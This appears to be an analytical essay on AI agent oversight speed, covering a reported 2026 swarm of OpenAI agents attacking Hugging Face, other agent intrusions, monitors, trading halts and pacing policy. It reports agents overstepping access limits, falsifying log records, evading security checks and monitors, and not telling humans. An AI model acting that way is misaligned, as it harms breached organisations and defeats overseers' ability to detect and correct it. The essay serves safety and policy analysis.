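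Other parts of the operation were less impressive. Several agents confidently predicted when their environments would restart and were wrong. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful at Hugging Face. Some rules for coordination worked well, but even AI agents can be too slow to oversee another agent. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

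Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents also used forbidden methods more often the longer they worked.

OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. In one example, an agent copied the answer from a part of the system it wasn't supposed to reach, and training rewarded it for the result. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, with no prediction of what else it will lead to, so a process with limited foresight had produced agents that could plan. Their dangerous habits could spread through training before anyone at OpenAI recognised them.

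### Did they hide what they were doing?

The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another objected when a peer suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, and the peer dropped the idea.

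None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board told a human. An automated search of the records found only three to six that considered it, and some of those concluded that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to report to. OpenAI could not count on the agents to raise the alarm, so it depended entirely on its own monitoring.

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests aimed at the imagined grader. OpenAI found little evidence that agents had tried to fool human reviewers, and says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its monitors see. So concealment probably doesn't explain OpenAI's delay, since its staff had seen the message board weeks earlier.

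Evasion may have contributed to the delay at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, including Hugging Face's. They also note that very successful tampering might leave no trace for them to find.

Some of this evidence is weaker than its precise numbers make it look. The three investigators had six days on the premises and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made several errors that they took some time to notice, and they can't rule out that it misled them. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

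OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine, agreed on the list of questions with them, and could remove unpublished information from their report. The investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from deletions noted in the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's response or check its separate report, so they did not verify the dates of the earlier warnings, which come from OpenAI.

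### Other incidents

In another case involving OpenAI, an agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The agent's speed can't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice, because an intruder who needed a week to do the same thing would still have finished more than a month before OpenAI knew. The most likely explanation is that nobody was looking, though the dates alone don't rule out concealment.

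Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. At least three months passed between the earliest evaluation and the disclosure. Anthropic must have known before then, so this gap is an upper limit on how long detection took. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, in an incident involving 122 runs in late July. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too, so the behaviour is probably not limited to OpenAI's models.

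In November 2025, Anthropic had described a different kind of case, an espionage campaign directed by people who intended the harm. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them.

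The human operators chose the targets and disguised their purpose, while the AI supplied most of the speed. It is hard to say whether the planning or the speed caused more harm, because the operators might have reached fewer of the thirty targets with a slower tool, but the AI's speed would have been no help in choosing which organisations to attack.

The table compares the intervals for all these cases. A dash marks an interval that can't be calculated from the dates above, and "harm" means the first time data was accessed or lost.

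| Incident | Start to harm | Harm to detection | Detection to halt | Likely source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, noticed by Hugging Face | 3.2 days | about 2 days | under a day | a weekend, and the agents' speed |
| The same intrusion, noticed by OpenAI | 3.2 days | 8.3 days | 5.6 hours, after the intrusion had ended | misread warnings |
| OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | — | alert came 2.7 hours before the harm | 5.6 hours | the agents' speed |
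| Medicare portal | — | at least 6 weeks | — | probably nobody looking |
| Anthropic's evaluations | — | at most 4 months | — | — |
| AI Security Institute's tests | — | — | — | — |
| Espionage campaign | — | — | about 10 days | — |

The times for Hugging Face are measured from when the agents reached the internet, and those to detection and halt are based on the assumption that the company noticed on Monday. For OpenAI, the time to detection is measured to the 19 July alert, because its staff did not connect the earlier alerts with any harm outside the company.

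Where we can identify a cause, speed was decisive only on 19 July. It may have contributed at Hugging Face, and it mattered little in the longest delays. This counts against the view that overseers lose mainly because machines are too fast for them. It is less of a problem for the definition of response time, which includes the days when nobody was looking. But if those days explain most of the delay, we can learn more from the record so far about human attention than about how fast AI acts.

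These are only a few cases, and four of the table's seven rows concern OpenAI's agents. The companies mostly reported on themselves and had reasons to present their responses favourably. Many of the agents were in tests that deliberately removed some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI says its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' versions have.

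The table also includes only incidents that somebody detected. If an agent broke into a system in 2025 and nobody has noticed yet, that incident has already gone undetected for longer than any in the table. Quick detections may be missing too, because a company that stops an agent within five minutes may not publish a report. We therefore can't use these cases to calculate a typical detection time or to say how often agents act faster than their overseers can respond.

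### Everyday approval

Most oversight of AI agents is more routine. A programmer lets an agent change some code, and someone checks the change before it becomes part of the product. The usual way to propose a change is a pull request, which a reviewer can accept ("merge") or reject. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can undo ("revert") it.

In a study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026), pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The share that reviewers merged stayed flat, as did the share later reverted. On the face of it, reviewers kept up with twice the work without letting mistakes through at a higher rate.

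Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team used to receive 100 pull requests a month, merged 80 and later reverted 2% of those. At 2.09 times the volume and the same rates, it merges 167 and reverts about three instead of one or two. If its reviewers still spend 50 hours a month on reviewing, they have 14 minutes for each request instead of 30. The unchanged merge rate doesn't show whether they have become more efficient, handed part of the checking to AI tools, or started reading less carefully.

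A flat revert rate also doesn't show whether reviewers are catching faults as well as before, because people revert only the faults they notice. If 4% of merged changes were faulty at first and people noticed half of those, they would revert 2%. If 8% are faulty now and they notice a quarter, they still revert 2%, but the number of unnoticed faults would have risen from fewer than two a month to ten. The figures that He and colleagues report fit this scenario and fit equally well with reviewers who notice faults as reliably as ever.

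Reviewers who must approve each change are "in the loop," in Scharre's terms. A faster agent gives them more changes to review, not less warning time, and they can either let the queue grow or give each item less attention.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code in 2026 suggest that many users don't want to approve every step. Users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a human message and its next stop.

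The experienced users appear to be moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. This may be sensible, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless and easy to undo, and someone who clicks "yes" all day may stop reading the requests. But speed matters more when the agent doesn't wait for approval. Half of the turns ended within about 45 seconds, so a supervisor would often have had less than a minute to notice a mistake and interrupt. The longest turns gave people more time, but few people will watch an agent closely throughout one. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

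A 93% approval rate could mean that users are careless or that the agent behaves well. If 7% of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those, their review was perfect. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, since a user may stop an agent because it is about to delete a database or because they want a different file name. To measure the quality of review, a company could insert requests that users ought to refuse but that do no harm if approved, and count how many they approve.

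## Faster monitoring or slower deployment

If catastrophe depends on whether the warning time is shorter than the response time, overseers can either respond faster or give themselves more time. For AI agents, responding faster mostly means monitoring them with software. Overseers can gain time by limiting how fast agents act or how quickly developers build and release new models. Stock exchanges have done some of both since 1988, with rules that stop trading automatically.

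### Trading halts

On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. A year later, the exchanges adopted a rule that stops the whole market if it falls too far. The present version works as follows:

1. Computers compare the S&P 500 index with its level at the previous day's close.
2. If the index falls 7% before 3:25 p.m., every American stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes.
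3. During the pause, traders can read the news, cancel orders and enter new ones.
4. The exchanges reopen each share with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.
5. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

After the Flash Crash, regulators added a rule for individual shares. A computer sets a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% on either side for large companies. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

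The computer can halt trading quickly without determining why prices are falling, which gives people time for the slower task of working out what has happened. Prices can't move during the halt, so it both shortens the response time and lengthens the warning time.

The evidence on whether halts work is mixed. In the Flash Crash, prices recovered just after a five-second pause in one futures contract. The market-wide halt never took effect that day, because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%. In March 2020, the market-wide halt took effect on four days. On three of them, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, presumably because a 15-minute pause did nothing about the pandemic that worried investors. A working group that included the exchanges later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though nobody can say how far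 prices would have fallen without them.

China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour in total. Regulators then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that investors who expected the market to close hurried to sell while they could, which pushed prices toward the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing) shows that this can happen in a mathematical model of a market, where the possibility of a halt makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

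Investors who see a trading halt coming will sell faster to get out before it, but a program that sells at a fixed rate regardless of price won't. A halt can therefore calm a market full of such programs but speed up selling in a market full of people.

### Automated monitoring of AI agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents. The company had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Existing safety checks evaluated each action separately, and OpenAI found that every step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

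OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole record of a session. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. A trading halt likewise uses software to stop the process and leaves the judgement to a person.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about these situations, so the test is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

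When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". That cost presumably grows with the number of agents, so a company under pressure to save money will be tempted to monitor less.

### Does defence speed up too?

An optimist can argue that AI speeds up defence as much as attack, leaving the balance between warning and response times unchanged, and there is some evidence for this. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model got limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws,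 OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. Human testers would probably have taken longer. Defenders can also search their own systems before anyone attacks.

False alarms make automated defence less useful than its speed suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers run a million agent sessions a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 100 full-time reviewers, who would see about 100 false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, many would dismiss alarms out of habit. OpenAI reports that it made its first monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

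A monitor may also share errors with the system it watches. If two monitors each miss a tenth of the bad sessions and their errors are unrelated, only one bad session in a hundred gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same sessions, the second adds nothing, and one in ten still gets through. Two different models can also fail together if both rely on the monitored model's chain of thought. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that text. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It behaved better than its predecessor overall, so it appears to be safer but also harder to monitor.

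Outside reviewers can find some of the shared errors. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

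Human decisions remain slow even with perfect monitors. Suppose we split the reaction time in Schwartau's rule into H, the time people take to decide what to do, and A, the time to carry it out. With W as the warning time and D as the detection time, the overseers succeed if W > D + H + A. Now suppose AI makes the attack s times as fast, and makes detection and action s times as fast too, but people decide at the same speed as before. The condition becomes

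W/s > D/s + H + A/s

or, multiplying by s,

W > D + A + sH

As long as H is more than zero, the defenders will lose if s is large enough. If they have 48 hours of warning, and detection takes ten hours, the decision four and the action two, they finish with 32 hours to spare. When everything except the decision happens ten times as fast, they have 4.8 hours and need 5.2. If they could decide in 24 minutes instead of four hours, they would stay ahead until everything else was 90 times as fast.

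For governments, H can be years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Letting the monitor decide as well would reduce H to zero, but it would also remove the slow human judgement that sometimes prevents a disaster. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty one night in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov had only minutes, but he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the radar operators he called saw nothing. He reported a malfunction, whereas an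 automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

A user can restart an agent session a minute after a mistaken pause, but nobody can reverse a mistaken nuclear launch. Companies can therefore automate pauses, as OpenAI does, and leave irreversible decisions to people. Scharre thinks AI could help with those decisions too, if it gave people earlier and more reliable information.

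### Safeguards that a system can learn to avoid

The three objections so far also apply to blind processes, but the fear that an agent could learn to avoid trading halts does not. Brookings extends this fear to other safeguards. Regulators approve a drug assuming it will stay the same afterwards, and nuclear safety rules rely on radioactive material staying where it is. But AI agents can adapt after release, and anyone who has the software can send copies across the world in seconds.

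The band rule for shares can miss a steady fall. Because the band follows the recent average, a share that falls by 1% a minute stays only 3% or 4% below that average, and it could lose 45% of its value in an hour without triggering the pause. A clumsy selling program might cause such a fall by accident, while a program that modeled the rule could plan one to avoid the pause.

Brookings goes too far when it calls testing before release meaningless. Most current models don't change after release, and tests can find many faults. But an agent can learn a lot within one long task, and OpenAI says its long-running model could learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. That supports Brookings' main point, although OpenAI did notice the problem in this case.

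### Three kinds of tempo

If faster monitoring has these limits, overseers may prefer slower deployment. That term can refer to three policies, which help different people.

| What slows down | Methods | Whose oversight loop it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Approval steps, rate limits | Users, operators and security teams watching a running agent |
| Releases | Staged access, longer testing | Developers, outside testers, and companies that need to repair their software |
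| Development | Pauses, waiting periods, capability limits | Safety researchers, company boards and legislators |

An approval step lets a reviewer take as long as she likes, but approval can become routine, as it may have for some users of Claude Code. The step may work better if the agent has to ask only before irreversible actions.

Rate limits avoid this problem because nobody has to approve anything. They help when the harm takes many actions, but not when a single command deletes the database. A limit also has to cover the whole group of agents. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board in July had been allowed one action a minute, together they could still have taken 72,000 an hour.

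Staged access means releasing a model to a few people first. This limits any damage, because fewer copies are running, and lets the developer learn from mistakes before they spread. OpenAI says this approach revealed the problems in its long-running model that its tests had missed. Staged access also gives other companies time to repair their software before everyone has a model that can find the flaws. But delaying a public release doesn't prevent incidents inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

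Slowing development helps people whose response takes months or years. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, defines "pacing the frontier" in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. This also delays the release of new models, but it does not slow agents that are already running.

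One recent proposal would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. Even if AI could do all the remaining work instantly, a 14-day wait would limit a chain of models that each helped to build the next to 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six.

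Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile seem a closer comparison, because a waiting period also delays each generation. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so progress could still be fast if the improvements were large.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. The September pause lasted 11 days.

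Engineers had time to repair containment during these pauses, but the pauses were far too short for a legislature to pass a law, or for researchers to find out why the agents had behaved as they did and how to prevent it in the next model.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Smaller experiments continue,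 so the delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a recent METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that progresses twice as fast but stops completely for six weeks of the year still makes 1.77 times as much progress as in the year before, so one such delay is small compared with the acceleration it is supposed to offset.

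### The debate on pace

At the end of July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They aren't asking for a slowdown now, but they want the tools in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

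In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down now so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has started to accelerate its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents might do. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

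He proposes three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

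President Trump, by contrast, rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed out that Meta delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His view is compatible with the speed argument if individual companies can be relied on to slow down when they need to. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* doubt that they can, because they compete with each other.

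In November, Pachocki suggested that companies measure how well their models predict the next piece of text, and agree not to pass a set score until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that the proposal names no first threshold and that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. The proposal fits the speed argument well because the length of the pause would depend on how long the overseers need, whereas an 11-day pause ends whether or not they are ready, unless the company extends it.

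Amodei's second essay on pacing, published with the November announcement, proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally, and before selling it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan relies on a regulator that nobody oversees, and that rules written for rich companies tend to protect them from competitors.

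Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

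### What slowing down costs

Delay postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will one day prevent a million deaths a year, and that a six-week delay postpones all of this by six weeks. The delay would then lead to about 115,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. With eight billion people alive, it would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about one in 70,000. That is a small reduction, but a delay that nobody uses well might not reduce the chance at all.

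Competition puts the first company to slow down at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to the prisoners in that dilemma. If two companies would both prefer a safe pace to a race, but each gains by racing whatever the other does, they will both race. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors didn't seem to mind, although a single day's price is weak evidence.

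What a country loses by slowing down may also depend on whether it slows the release of models or their development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese companies would also wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Nobody has tested these estimates.

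War is the most worrying case, because the slower side can lose. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre describes a possible "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another so quickly that the fighting escalates before any commander can intervene. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s because people cannot react in time. He expects this kind of machine control to spread over several decades, perhaps to swarms of thousands of drones on both sides.

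A stock exchange can stop a crash because all the trading goes through it and everyone accepts its rules. Nobody has that authority over two opposing armies, so neither side can pause the fighting. Each also has a reason to make its weapons faster if it thinks the other will. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked what his country would do if its competitors used machines that made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it. He also thinks that armies can choose how they use the technology and that many American officers want to keep people in control.

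### Where foresight changes the advice

Someone who thinks danger depends on speed and someone who thinks it depends on foresight would agree about much of this. Both would want monitors that can pause an agent, and both would accept a pause that engineers use to repair a broken server. They disagree about how much extra time helps by itself.

Slowing a blind process such as a worm usually gives overseers more warning, which they can use even if they did nothing to prepare, because the worm does not try to hide. If a planner conceals itself until nobody can stop it, there is no warning at any speed, and slowing it helps only if overseers use the extra time for inspections that could expose it. If each week of inspection has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 47% after six weeks and 72% after twelve. If the system can recognise the inspections and pass them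 all, even two years of them would not expose it.

The best kind of rule also depends on whether the danger comes from speed or foresight. A fixed waiting period of 14 days is enough to catch a fault that appears within a week. But a planner that knows about the rule can wait it out, so inspectors need to come unannounced, as the embezzler's auditor did. Someone worried about foresight might also support methods such as MONA, which limits what a system learns to plan for but doesn't slow it down, so the speed argument gives no reason to use it.

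Amodei's case for pacing relies more on inspection than on delay. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people significantly, so studying them would have revealed little about deception. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The embedded evaluators he proposes would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, which might reveal bad tendencies before a model is capable enough to hide them.

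*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, similarly treats restraint as valuable because safety research takes time, and expresses hope that AI can do some of that research. If it can, human researchers would get more done during a pause of a given length than they would alone. But they would have to check the work of systems that might be hiding something, and OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that reading a model's chain of thought will not be enough. How long a pause would need to be depends on how quickly researchers find a better way to check.
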